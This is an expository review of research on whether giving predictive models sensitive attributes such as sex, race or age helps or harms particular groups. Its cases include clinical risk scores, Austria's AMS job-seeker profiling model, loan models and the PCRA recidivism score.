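With the shared model, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in four of the six datasets. The researchers found violations in five datasets when they measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, and in five when they measured calibration. On held-out patients, the shared model was less accurate overall in four datasets and more accurate in one, although the researchers describe the aware models as better for the population as a whole.

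Some of the largest losses were measured on very few patients. The apnoea test set is a fifth of the data, about 230 people, and includes only about ten women under 30, so one changed prediction moves that group's error rate by about ten points. The researchers also used a 10% significance level, not the usual 5%. Without a correction for the number of tests, six independent tests at that level would produce at least one false positive 47% of the time, even if the six groups did not really differ.

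Both shared and separate models left some groups worse off. Separate models did better overall in five of the six datasets, yet in four of them some group lost more than seven points. Changing the design could also shift harm from one group to another. In the cardio_eicu data, the shared model violated fair use for older men, and giving each combination of sex and age its own weight fixed that violation but created one for older women.

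### Mending a violation

A developer can respond to a violation by giving the harmed group a different model's predictions. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried this on data from 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, about half of whom died. Their aware model used sex and race, and using race in clinical scores raises further problems with data quality. Its test error was 1.4 percentage points lower overall than the unaware model's, but 2.7 points higher for Black men and 1.9 points higher for men whose race was recorded as "other". Men in the "other" group would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race, so the model violated envy-freeness too.

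Giving both groups the unaware model's predictions removed their losses and left everyone else's predictions unchanged. Decoupled classifiers did even better for some groups. For Black women, the aware model was wrong in about 55.5% of cases, and a model fitted to Black women alone cut the error by more than 30 percentage points.

That gain is probably less certain than it looks. The test set has about 410 patients spread over six groups. If developers use the same patients to pick the best of three models for each group and to measure the gain, some of the gain will be due to chance.

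### Why the attribute can hurt

Since an ideal model would not lose accuracy in any group, these losses must come from limits on the model or the data. For example, a logistic regression adds up its inputs, so it cannot represent an effect that depends on a combination of them.

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with 101 invented patients and no inputs other than sex and age.

| Group | Have the condition | Do not | Unaware model's mistakes | Aware model's mistakes |
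|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The unaware model, which has to give everyone the same answer, predicts "no condition" and makes 50 mistakes. The aware model makes 24, so training selects it, but all 24 are on young women, whom the unaware model always classified correctly.

No choice of weights avoids this. Let an older man's score be b, and let the model add u for being young and f for being female. A score above zero means "has the condition". The model is right about older men only if b is negative, and right about young men and older women only if b + u and b + f are both positive. A young woman's score is b + u + f, which equals (b + u) + (b + f) − b. All three parts are then positive, so the model wrongly predicts that she has the condition. The model must therefore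 get at least one of the four groups wrong, and it makes the fewest mistakes when that group is the smallest.

A separate weight for each combination of sex and age would solve the problem in this example. It is not enough when another input relates to the outcome differently in each group. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a single measurement x predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. In the majority, everyone with x above zero is positive and everyone else is negative, while in the minority the reverse is true. Half of each group is positive.

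Without the group as an input, the most accurate linear rule classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly. Adding the group as an input lets the rule use a different cut-off on x for each group, but x still has only one weight. If that weight is positive, higher values of x make a positive prediction more likely in both groups, which is the wrong direction for the minority. The rule then does best on the minority by moving the cut-off so far that everyone in it gets the same label, which is right half the time. If the weight is negative, accuracy on the majority is at most 50% instead, and if it is zero, accuracy is 50% on both groups. No linear rule therefore exceeds 50% accuracy on both groups.

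With 80 people in the majority and 20 in the minority, the unaware rule has an accuracy gap of 100 points. The aware rule classifies all of the majority and half of the minority correctly, which cuts the gap to 50 points. Separate rules for the two groups classify everyone correctly, so there is no gap.

### The cost of coupling

Dwork and colleagues call a classifier "coupled" when the groups have to share parts of it, and they measure how much accuracy the sharing can cost. Fix a family of classifiers, such as all linear rules that may use the group as an input. For any population, find the loss (for example, the share of people misclassified) of the best single classifier in the family. Then find the loss when each group may have its own classifier from the same family. The cost of coupling is the largest difference between the two over all possible populations:

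cost of coupling = max over populations of [loss of the best single classifier − loss of the best separate classifiers]

The paper's Lemma 1 connects the cost of coupling to conflict between groups. If the cost of coupling is φ, there is a population in which, whichever classifier the developer uses for everyone, some group's loss would be at least φ lower with another classifier from the same family.

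1. Take the population where the difference is largest. Let c be any single classifier, and let c₁ and c₂ be the best separate classifiers for groups 1 and 2. Since even the best single classifier has a loss φ higher than the separate pair, the loss of c is at least φ higher too.
2. The loss for the whole population is the average of the two groups' losses, weighted by their shares of the population, ν₁ and ν₂. Therefore ν₁ × [loss of c in group 1 − loss of c₁ in group 1] + ν₂ × [loss of c in group 2 − loss of c₂ in group 2] ≥ φ.
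3. A weighted average of two numbers cannot reach φ if both are below φ. In at least one group, then, c has a loss at least φ higher than that group's own classifier.

In the example where two equal-sized groups have opposite patterns, the best single linear rule classifies 75% of people correctly. Separate rules classify everyone correctly, a gain of 25 points overall, and the group that the shared rule classifies less accurately could gain 50 points.

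Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the cost of coupling is at least 1/4 for linear regression (measured by squared error), linear classification rules, and decision trees with a limited number of leaves. For linear rules, the proof uses four groups of equal size, arranged like the patient groups above. Any single linear rule misclassifies at least one group, or a quarter of the people, while a separate rule for each sex makes no mistakes. The result extends to logistic regression.

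Decision trees can split on group, but if the number of leaves is limited, one shared tree can still be less accurate than a separate tree for each group. Suppose the outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to s + 1 questions is odd, and one of those questions is the person's group. A tree does no better than chance on anyone it classifies before splitting on all s + 1 questions. With at most 2^s leaves, a shared tree does this for at least half the people and gets about half of them wrong, so its overall error rate is at least about a quarter. A tree for only one group has to split on just the other s questions, so 2^s leaves are enough.

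Because the cost of coupling is a maximum, the theorem proves that such populations exist but not that they are common. It also compares a group's result with the best result the model family could give that group, whereas the rationality condition compares the group's result with the unaware model's. In the opposite-pattern example, the aware rule serves the minority better than the unaware rule did, but coupling still leaves the minority worse off than the best rule in the family would.

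### Separate classifiers and borrowed data

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose decoupling, which means training on each group separately. Their procedure keeps several classifiers per group, which differ in how many people they label positive. It then tries every combination of one classifier per group and selects the combination with the lowest "joint loss", which can include a penalty for differences between groups.

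The size of that penalty matters. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two groups' error rates, and let the joint loss be

(1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂|

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on equality. With error rates of 10% and 30% and λ = 0.8, the joint loss is 0.24. If the developer deliberately worsens the better group's predictions until its error rate is also 30%, the joint loss falls to 0.12. Dwork and colleagues show that this loss can reward pure harm only when λ is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, it equals the error rate of the worse-off group, so making the other group's predictions worse brings no benefit.

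Separate training leaves small groups with little data. To compensate, Dwork and colleagues use transfer learning, which means learning one task partly from data on a related one. When the procedure trains a classifier for group k, it also uses everyone else's records, but with a weight θ between 0 and 1:

minimise (mistakes in group k) + θ × (mistakes in all other groups)

The classifier learns only from its own group when θ is 0 and from everyone equally when θ is 1. The best value depends on the group's size and on how similarly classifiers perform across groups. Once a group is large enough, the paper's bound on the error is lowest when θ is 0.

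The researchers tested the decoupled method on 47 public datasets (one passage gives 45) with linear regression. Lacking sensitive attributes, they used the first suitable yes/no feature in each dataset as a stand-in. The original features included an airline, a day and the row of the white king in a chess position. They compared a regression without this feature, a regression with it as an input, and the decoupled method. Decoupling reduced the error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. But without transfer learning, the single regression with the feature as an input clearly beat decoupling on a number of datasets.

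Because it uses stand-ins, the experiment tests splitting data on an arbitrary feature, and demographic groups may differ in other ways. The researchers also average the two groups' errors, so their plots do not show whether one group gained at the other's expense.

A small test on photographs did use gender. The task was to recognise suits, and the data had 462 suits worn by men and 44 worn by women. The single classifier's ten highest-ranked pictures of women included one of a woman in a tuxedo, an outfit more typical of the men. Adding gender as an input did not change those ten pictures, but decoupling replaced two. Both the single and the decoupled classifiers were 94.5% accurate, and Dwork and colleagues present the result only as an anecdote.

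Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, divide people into groups without using recorded attributes. They point out that one classifier for every combination of gender, race and age would leave each with too few records, and that hospitals often have to strip such attributes from shared data. Their algorithm learns from the other inputs how to sort people into groups while training a classifier for each group. It aims for rationality and envy-freeness, and in their experiments it outperformed methods that had access to the attributes. However, both conditions apply to the groups the algorithm finds, so women over 60 might be spread across several of these groups and still do worse on average than they would with a single model.

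### When splitting pays

Wang and colleagues define the "benefit of splitting" as the worst-off group's loss under the best unaware classifier, minus the worst-off group's loss when each group has its own best classifier. With ideal models, splitting helps most when the groups have similar inputs but different chances of the outcome. Wang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Split Classifiers on Group Fairness*, a shorter version of the work, calculate the benefit when both groups have the same distribution of inputs, measuring loss as the average distance between a classifier's score and the true chance of the outcome.

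In that case, the benefit of separate scores is exactly half the average difference between the groups' true chances. For example, if people with the same inputs have a 90% chance in one group and a 40% chance in the other, the best shared score is 65%, which is off by 25 points for both groups. Separate scores can be exact.

For such groups, neither more data nor a more flexible model can fix the unaware classifier. With real data, though, splitting can also reduce accuracy. According to Wang and colleagues, its net effect depends on how much the groups' best classifiers disagree and how accurate they are, how similar the groups' inputs are, and how complex the model is relative to the number of records. A complex model trained on a small group may overfit, learning the quirks of a few records, and the resulting loss can exceed the benefit of splitting.

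The clinical results fit this account. With separate models, the worst-off group lost 0.6 points or less in the mortality data (25,366 patients) and in cardio_mimic (5,289 patients). In the three datasets with fewer than 1,500 people, it lost between 7.8 and 8.6 points. The exception is saps, where a group lost 23.3 points although the dataset has 7,797 patients. One of its attributes is HIV status, so some groups may be small.

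### Limits on checking

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the most reliable way to avoid a violation is to check for one. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, studied how often such a check can be trusted. They define the "benefit of personalization" as the smallest accuracy gain that any group gets from the aware model, so a negative value means at least one group is worse off.

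Their example uses UCI Adult, a public dataset, and a logistic regression that receives sex, race and immigration status, which together define eight groups. On 24,720 held-out people, adding these attributes cut the overall error rate from 19.5% to 19.3%, but six of the eight groups did worse. The error rate fell by 2.8 points for white resident men and rose by 2.8 points for non-white resident men. As a result, the non-white men's error rate went from 0.5 points below the white men's to 5.1 points above it.

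The example also shows how unstable such estimates are. Among non-white resident women, adding the attributes reduced errors by 1.1 points on the 265 women in the training data but increased them by 1.2 points on the 248 women held out.

Each additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves the average group size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that if a model uses 19 such attributes, which make 524,288 groups, no statistical test could reliably tell whether every group gains at least one point of accuracy or some group loses. This holds even with data on all eight billion people alive, or about 15,000 people per group. With 50,000 people, a more usual size for medical data, the limit is three attributes. Their rule of thumb is that a test is unreliable when there are more groups than people per group.

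As a rough calculation, suppose every group's true gain in accuracy is exactly one point, and the aware and unaware models disagree about everyone. With 15,000 people, the standard error of a group's measured gain is about 0.8 points. More than 50,000 of the 524,288 groups would then appear to lose accuracy by chance alone, and a group that truly lost accuracy would be hard to distinguish from these.

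The paper gives a test's smallest achievable error as 13% with 18 attributes and 97% with 19. It defines this error as the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. A coin toss achieves an average of 50%, and Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) note in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* that a bound of this kind cannot exceed one half. The 97% makes sense if it is the sum of the two rates, because a sum close to 100% means the test is hardly better than guessing.

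Cornelis and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which covers groups of unequal size and predictions of quantities as well as yes/no answers. For a classifier with d groups of m people each and a required gain of ε, it is

error of any test ≥ ½ × [1 − √((1 + ε²)^m − 1) / (2√d)]

For eight billion people and a gain of one point, this gives at least 6% with 16 attributes and at least 48% with 17, so the limit on the number of attributes is two lower than in the 2022 result. With 100 people, even one attribute is too many, since the bound exceeds 40%. For the six group sizes in the apnoea example and a required gain of 2.6 points, the version for unequal groups gives a bound of about 46%.

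These limits are worst cases, because the formula assumes that one model is right and the other wrong about every person, which makes the comparison as noisy as possible. Real pairs of models agree about most people. But even if they disagree about only one person in ten, the limit rises only from 17 attributes to 20, because each extra attribute halves the groups again. The limits also apply to confirming a benefit for every group at once. Checking a single large group, such as women over 60 in a national health record, is much easier.

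Cornelis and colleagues used their method on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, to assess whether a neural network should receive age and race as inputs. One version predicted whether a patient would stay longer than three days, and another predicted the length of the stay. They measured the gains on 13,337 patients.

| Group | Gain in accuracy, stay over three days (points) | Reduction in squared error, length of stay |
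|---|---|---|
| White, 45 and over | +0.63 | 0.0021 |
| White, 18 to 45 | +0.44 | 0.0023 |
| Non-white, 45 and over | −0.26 | 0.0108 |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | −2.16 | 0.0212 |

Adding the attributes hurt younger non-white patients the most on the yes/no question but helped them the most on the length of stay. For the yes/no question, the researchers required a gain of 0.2 points and found that any test would have a worst-case error above 40%, so these data are not enough to determine whether the attributes help every group. The researchers suggest that a hospital in this position would probably keep the unaware classifier. For the length of stay, the lower bound on worst-case error was below 5%, and they concluded that every group benefits. That conclusion is fragile because the smallest gain, 0.0021, barely exceeds the required 0.002, and a low bound does not guarantee that a test is accurate.

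## Gender in job-seeker profiling: similar accuracy, wider selection gaps

The clinical studies tested whether disclosing their sex or age gave patients more accurate predictions. In public employment services, which use similar models to decide which unemployed people get help, the debate has been about who receives it. In 2018 Austria's service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began testing a model that used gender to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, approximated the Austrian setting with Swiss data. Removing gender barely changed their models' performance, but it brought the shares of men and women excluded from job training much closer together.

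### Austria's AMS algorithm

*Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz* (Bachberger-Strolz) traces the model to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping the unemployed. The research firm Synthesis built it, and Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter documented the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). The model makes two forecasts for each person and uses them to sort people into three groups.

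| Group | Rule | Planned treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | over 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next 7 months | less support |
| Middle | everyone else | most of the training and other support |
| Low chances | under 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next 24 months | referral to an outside counselling service |

Advisers kept the final decision, and AMS described the model as a second opinion.

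Holl and colleagues give the equation for the short-term forecast, a logistic regression. Its reference case is a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, a steady work record and a job in services. His total is 0.10, which the logistic function converts to a 52% chance. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, and having care duties, which the model records only for women, subtracts another 0.15. An otherwise identical woman therefore scores 49%, or 45% with care duties. Several other weights are much larger, such as −0.70 for being 50 or over and −0.80 for an earlier spell of unemployment lasting six months or more. In a document published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, AMS defended its inputs on grounds of accuracy and pointed out that past employment had the strongest influence.

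Holl and colleagues report how many cases with a complete four-year record fell into the high and low groups. The middle row below shows the remaining cases.

| Group | Men (270,000 cases) | Women (170,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | 39% | 21% |
| Middle | 58% | 74% |
| Low chances | 3% | 5% |

Critics concentrated on the bottom row, because AMS would not offer its training to people in the low group. Höltgen and Oliver attribute the difference between 5% and 3% to the penalties for women. However, the −0.14 belongs to the short-term equation, which only decides who enters the high group. The long-term forecast decides who enters the low group, and Holl and colleagues do not print its weights. The short-term penalty moves some women from the high group to the middle one, where they would get more support. Women were thus more likely than men both to be denied training and to be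 in the middle group, for whom AMS intended it.

Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that the same scores from the Austrian model could give women more support than men if the service prioritized people with low chances of finding work, and less if it prioritized those with middling chances.

The equation also simplifies the real system. Szabo (2022) reports in *Algorithmic Profiling in the Austrian Labor Market* that AMS sorted people by combinations of characteristics and counted how many in each combination found work. AMS published the regression mainly to show which characteristics mattered. Another AMS document from epicenter.works describes a model with 371 terms, in which the effect of gender can vary with age, education and occupation, so the penalty probably varied among women.

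Researchers, journalists and privacy groups attacked the system soon after its publication. In August 2020, a few months before the planned national launch, Austria's data protection authority banned it for lack of a legal basis. AMS appealed and won in the Federal Administrative Court. The authority then appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, which ruled on 21 December 2023 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) treat that judgment as an early test of automated decisions in public administration.

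The Federal Administrative Court then ended the case by annulling the ban more than five years after the authority had issued it, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMS had already deleted all its data and development work in 2020, which made up nearly all of a project worth about 2.5 million euros. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said AMS would not revive the system. The court dispute was about how far the scores would determine advisers' decisions, not whether the system could use gender. A later section covers what the law permits on using gender as an input.

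### A fixed shift on an S-shaped curve

In a logistic regression, the group's weight shifts every member's total equally, but the effect on the score depends on where the person starts. The formula for L is

L(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p) at a score of p. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%, so a small shift in the input changes a score of 50% about five times as much as a score of 95%.

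Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with two people who are identical except for their group and who score 95% and 90%. The totals behind these scores are about 2.94 and 2.20, so the equation adds about 0.75 for every member of the favoured group. Someone whose total would otherwise be zero moves from 50% to L(0.75), or 68%. The difference between the groups is therefore 5 points near the top of the scale but 18 points at the cut-off. The model accepts people in the favoured group who score between 50% and 68%, but rejects people in the other group with the same records.

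The same calculation for the AMS equation gives a much smaller effect because the weight of −0.14 is small. To reach the 66% cut-off, a woman needs a record that would give a man a score of 69%, or 72% if she has care duties.

A cut-off can also widen gaps without the S-shaped curve. If everyone in group A has a 60% chance of a positive outcome and everyone in group B has a 40% chance, the base rates differ by 20 points. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a 50% cut-off then selects all of A and none of B.

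Höltgen and Oliver separate the two effects in a small experiment on census data from New York. Their models use education, either alone or with sex, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Besides logistic regression, they tried boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and can therefore give sex a different effect at each level of education.

| Model | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
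|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |
| Boosted trees with sex | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |

The logistic regression with sex as an input selects men who have an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification, but selects women only if they have at least a master's. Near the cut-off, its scores are too high for men and too low for women. Without sex, men and women both need a bachelor's degree, and the model selects more women than men because more of the women have higher degrees.

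The boosted trees also require a master's from women but raise the requirement for men to a bachelor's. They are slightly more accurate than the logistic regression, and their selection gap is 18 points instead of 26. In this example, about a third of the logistic regression's gap comes from applying one shift to everybody. The rest appears even in a model flexible enough to follow the data, because women in these data earn less than men with the same education.

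### Removing sex, race and citizenship

Höltgen and Oliver then compared aware and unaware models on three larger datasets, using logistic regression and boosted trees with a cut-off of 50%.

| Data | Predicted outcome | People | Base-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, income | earns over $50,000 | 1.7 million | sex 15 points, race 14 |
| US census, employment | has a job | 3.2 million | sex 6 points, race 6 |
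| Swiss labour data | works at least 6 of the next 24 months | 69,372 | gender 4 points, citizenship 17 |

The race comparison covers only people recorded as white or Black, so it uses slightly fewer records. The citizenship comparison is between Swiss and foreign job seekers.

Removing the attribute never reduced a model's accuracy by as much as 1% of its original value, and some unaware models were more accurate than their aware counterparts. The selection gap shrank by between 15% and 80%. Removing race shrank it by around 20% in the US data. Removing sex produced the largest reductions, about 80% for logistic regression on income and for boosted trees on employment. These are percentages of the original gap, so a large reduction can be only a few percentage points where the aware model's gap was small.

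In the Swiss data, removing citizenship also narrowed the selection gap. It reduced accuracy by less than 1%, even though citizenship has the widest base-rate gap in the study and so should be useful for prediction. Some gap remained, partly because Swiss and foreign job seekers can also differ in the other inputs, such as education and previous jobs.

Höltgen and Oliver approximated the AMS setting by using the Swiss data with the long-term AMS outcome and the 25% cut-off for the low group. AUROC, in the last column, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who found work than to one who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5.

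| Model | Men in the low group | Women in the low group | Gap (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

The gaps come from unrounded figures. With boosted trees, removing gender would have moved about 2% of women out of the low group and about 0.6% of men into it.

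The boosted trees, which have no fixed group coefficient, have the wide gap here, while the logistic regression has almost no gap. The logistic regression's S-shaped curve therefore cannot explain most of the difference in this test. The low group is also at the edge of the distribution, where few people score, so a small change in the model can double a group's share.

Deleting the gender weight would not fully remove gender from the AMS equation. The model records care duties only for women, so anyone with a "yes" in that column is a woman, and the model would still penalise her. An unaware version would have to drop care duties as well or record them for men too.

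### Model multiplicity

Several models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still make different predictions for many individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The predictions differ mostly for people whose chances are close to the cut-off, because reclassifying them reduces accuracy only slightly.

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 people, half of them women, and 500 of the women each have a 48% chance of a positive outcome. A model that predicts "negative" for all 500 is right for about 260 of them, and one that predicts "positive" is right for about 240. Predicting "positive" instead of "negative" therefore lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points but raises the share of women selected by 10 points.

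Höltgen and Oliver give limits on how far such models can diverge. If everyone's chance is at least c away from one half, a model within ε of the best possible accuracy can disagree with the best model about at most

ε / (2c)

of the population. If c is 5 points, giving up one point of accuracy allows different predictions for up to 10% of people. The selection gap can change by at most that share divided by the smaller group's share of the population. For two equal groups, this is 20 points.

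The data alone cannot determine which of these models to use, so whoever builds the system also chooses its selection gap. Höltgen and Oliver conclude that developers who include gender as a model input need a clear justification, and that a slight gain in accuracy should not automatically count as one. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) make the same observation about decisions throughout model development, many of which affect fairness far more than accuracy.

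Even a small loss of accuracy can add many wrong predictions. AMS based its short-term forecast on about 440,000 cases, and a loss of half a percentage point on that many would mean 2,200 more errors. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What this implies for accuracy gaps

Höltgen and Oliver measured selection gaps and overall accuracy, but not each group's accuracy. Overall accuracy can change little even when accuracy within each group changes a lot. If accuracy falls by 6 points in one of two equal-sized groups and rises by 5 in the other, overall accuracy falls by half a point, but the accuracy gap changes by 11 points. The sleep apnoea model showed a similar pattern, with a small overall change and a much larger one for women under 30.

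With ideal models, removing an attribute cannot make predictions more accurate for either group, so a gain in one group cannot offset a loss in the other. If overall accuracy falls by less than one point, a group that makes up half the population therefore loses less than two points. However, Black people make up only about 10% of the US income data used for the race comparison, so their accuracy could fall by nearly 10 points while overall accuracy fell by less than one.

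If only predictions near the cut-off change, the accuracy gap will barely move. In the example of the 500 women, predicting "positive" lowers women's accuracy by 0.4 points but changes their error rates far more. If 1,500 of the 5,000 women have a positive outcome, the false negative rate falls by 16 points (240 of 1,500) and the false positive rate rises by about 7 (260 of 3,500). The selection gap can therefore narrow while the accuracy gap shrinks, grows or stays the same.

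The AMS documentation does not answer the question either, because its hit rates leave out the middle group, which contains most job seekers. Holl and colleagues report that the model was correct for 80% of both the men and the women it placed in the high group, and for 85% of the men and 84% of the women it placed in the low group.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, measured errors by gender. They rebuilt the AMS model for young adults, which uses only the short-term forecast, and applied it to 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, holding out 30% for testing. Being a woman adds 0.20 to the total in this model, and having care duties subtracts 1.05. In the test data, young women found work 9 percentage points more often than young men, but the model's selection gap was 19 points. The published ratio implies that the model placed about 20% of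 women and 2% of men in the high group, where people get less support. Among those who did not find work, the false positive rate was 19 points higher for women, so the model would have withheld support more often from women who needed it than from men who needed it.

The model was 67% accurate overall, and the published rates imply roughly 59% for women and 72% for men. Predicting that nobody would find work would have been about 61% accurate for women and 70% for men, so most of this gap reflects how often each group found work. The test set had only about 200 people. Achterhold and colleagues tried several corrections but did not try removing gender, so their study does not show whether doing so would have narrowed the gap.

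Leaving out sensitive attributes does not guarantee equal errors. Kern and colleagues describe a Belgian study of the Flemish employment service, whose model excludes these attributes but more often wrongly labels migrants, disabled people and older people as likely to stay unemployed. Language skills and other inputs act as proxies. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, a study of German records by Kern, Bach and colleagues, found that models with high average performance can be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups. The models in its 2021 version did not use gender or nationality as inputs.

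### Should a score reflect real differences?

Defenders of the AMS model said that it follows "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible" (quoted by Höltgen and Oliver). If employers discriminate against women, women's chances really are lower, and a score that doesn't reflect this will overestimate how easily some women can find work. An employment service that gives less help to people with good prospects would then withhold help from women who need it. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that the penalties would in theory bring disadvantaged job seekers more support. Achterhold and colleagues point out that requiring equal shares of men and women in each group assumes that their chances are similar, which labour market studies contradict. Leaving gender out clearly harms women in some other settings, such as predicting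 reoffending.

Höltgen and Oliver reply that real differences do not determine a particular selection gap. A model's estimates depend on its form, its inputs and its cut-off, and they doubt that social data contain "true" probabilities that a model could uncover. Achterhold and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that a model should at least not amplify the differences in its data.

The New York experiment supports part of each side's case. The logistic regression's scores were wrong near the cut-off for both sexes, so a third of its selection gap did not reflect reality. A developer can detect this by comparing predicted and actual outcomes for each group around the cut-off. But the boosted trees still had a large gap, and without sex as an input they would treat men and women with the same education as equally likely to earn $50,000, although in the data they are not.

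An employment service with accurate scores must still decide whom to help. People with low predicted chances lose training if they are referred elsewhere, but the service could use the same scores to give them extra help. Neither the AMS equation nor the unaware alternatives estimate how much a person would gain from a course. AMS assumed that people in the middle group gain the most, and Höltgen and Oliver criticise it for relying on observational data to support such causal claims. They advise developers to build versions with and without sensitive attributes and compare them, and they acknowledge that in some health settings the benefits of using the attribute may outweigh the harms.

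## Sex in loan and recidivism scores: the cost of leaving it out

Removing gender from the Swiss job-seeker models barely reduced accuracy and made the treatment of men and women more similar. Lending and criminal justice are the best-known counterexamples. In the data researchers have examined, women repay loans more reliably than men with the same records, and women with a criminal record are arrested again less often than men with the same risk score. A score that leaves out sex therefore overstates women's risk, and some women are denied loans or supervised more strictly as a result.

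### Women in a loan model trained mostly on men

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) studied non-mortgage consumer loans. They trained logistic regressions and more flexible machine-learning models on public data about more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international lender, then simulated a lender's decisions under three kinds of law.

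| Law on gender data | Example | Resulting design |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders may collect and use it | Singapore | aware model |
| Lenders may collect it but not use it as a model input | European Union | train-only use |
| Lenders may do neither | United States | never used |

Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that banning gender data increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing men's and women's positive predictive values, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender has probably held women to a higher standard. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* describes one simulation in which letting the lender use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

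These figures are relative, so if a lender rejected 10% of women, a cut of 30 to 50% would lower the rate to between 5% and 7%. Positive predictive value is also an imperfect test, because it averages over everyone the lender approves, including people far above the cut-off. If more women than men have very safe records, approved women will repay more often even when the lender holds both sexes to the same standard. The data also contain no repayment records for the people Home Credit turned down.

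Ovchinnikov uses work experience to explain the mechanism. Women tend to have less experience than men, but a woman with three years may be as good a risk as a man with five. Because about 80% of past borrowers worldwide are men, a model that doesn't use gender treats an applicant with three years of experience much like a man and refuses the loan.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the chance of repaying, in percent, is

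80 + 2 × (years of experience) + 4 if the applicant is a woman

Suppose men average five years of work experience and women three, and 90% of each group repays their loans. A lender wants to approve applicants who have at least a 90% chance of repaying. With gender as an input, the model sets the cutoff at five years of experience for men and three for women.

Without gender, the lender fits a straight line to data in which 80% of borrowers are men. A line fitted by least squares passes through the averages of the data, here 4.6 years and 90%, so the lender now requires 4.6 years from everyone. It refuses women with 3 to 4.6 years, who have a 90% to 93% chance of repaying, and accepts men with 4.6 to 5 years, who have a chance just under 90%. The two groups have the same base rate, so a developer who compared only base rates would see no reason to include gender.

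Kelley and colleagues found that this account fits logistic regression better than machine learning. The machine-learning models had smaller gaps, predicted better and earned more. Their remaining discrimination arose because leaving out gender changed which inputs the training procedure built and selected from a long list of candidates. Suppose that having children goes with better repayment among women and worse repayment among men. The procedure keeps the column for children when gender is available, but without gender the two patterns cancel out and it drops the column, so the model loses the information about children as well as gender.

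A lender that may legally collect gender but not use it as an input can rebalance its training data by removing some men or duplicating some women. In the invented example, giving women half the weight lowers average experience to four years, and the lender then requires four years from everyone. More women get loans, but so do men with four years, who repay only 88% of the time. Kelley and colleagues likewise found that rebalancing reduced discrimination, with varying losses of profit and accuracy. They also tried using data that included gender to choose a model's settings, such as how many inputs it uses, and then fitting its weights without gender.

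A lender can train a second model in a country that allows gender data, then use it to predict the gender of applicants elsewhere. In the study, this worked better than either of the other two approaches. The model predicted gender correctly up to 91% of the time, and using its predictions cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. The predicted gender is in effect a deliberate proxy, and women whom the model misclassifies as men are still disadvantaged.

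### Equal scores, unequal reoffending

United States probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a score that omits sex, to decide which offenders need the most intensive services. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp tested it on 14,310 federal offenders in a 2016 study, which Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises. The score ranked both men and women well, but among people with "moderate" scores of 10 to 12, 37% of the women and 52% of the men were arrested again. At a given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

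If women make up 10% of the people with moderate scores, the arrest rate for the whole band is 50.5%, and a score that leaves out sex assigns that rate to everyone in it. This is 13.5 points too high for the women and 1.5 points too low for the men. A tool that flags everyone above 50% flags the whole band, and it is right about 37% of the women and 52% of the men.

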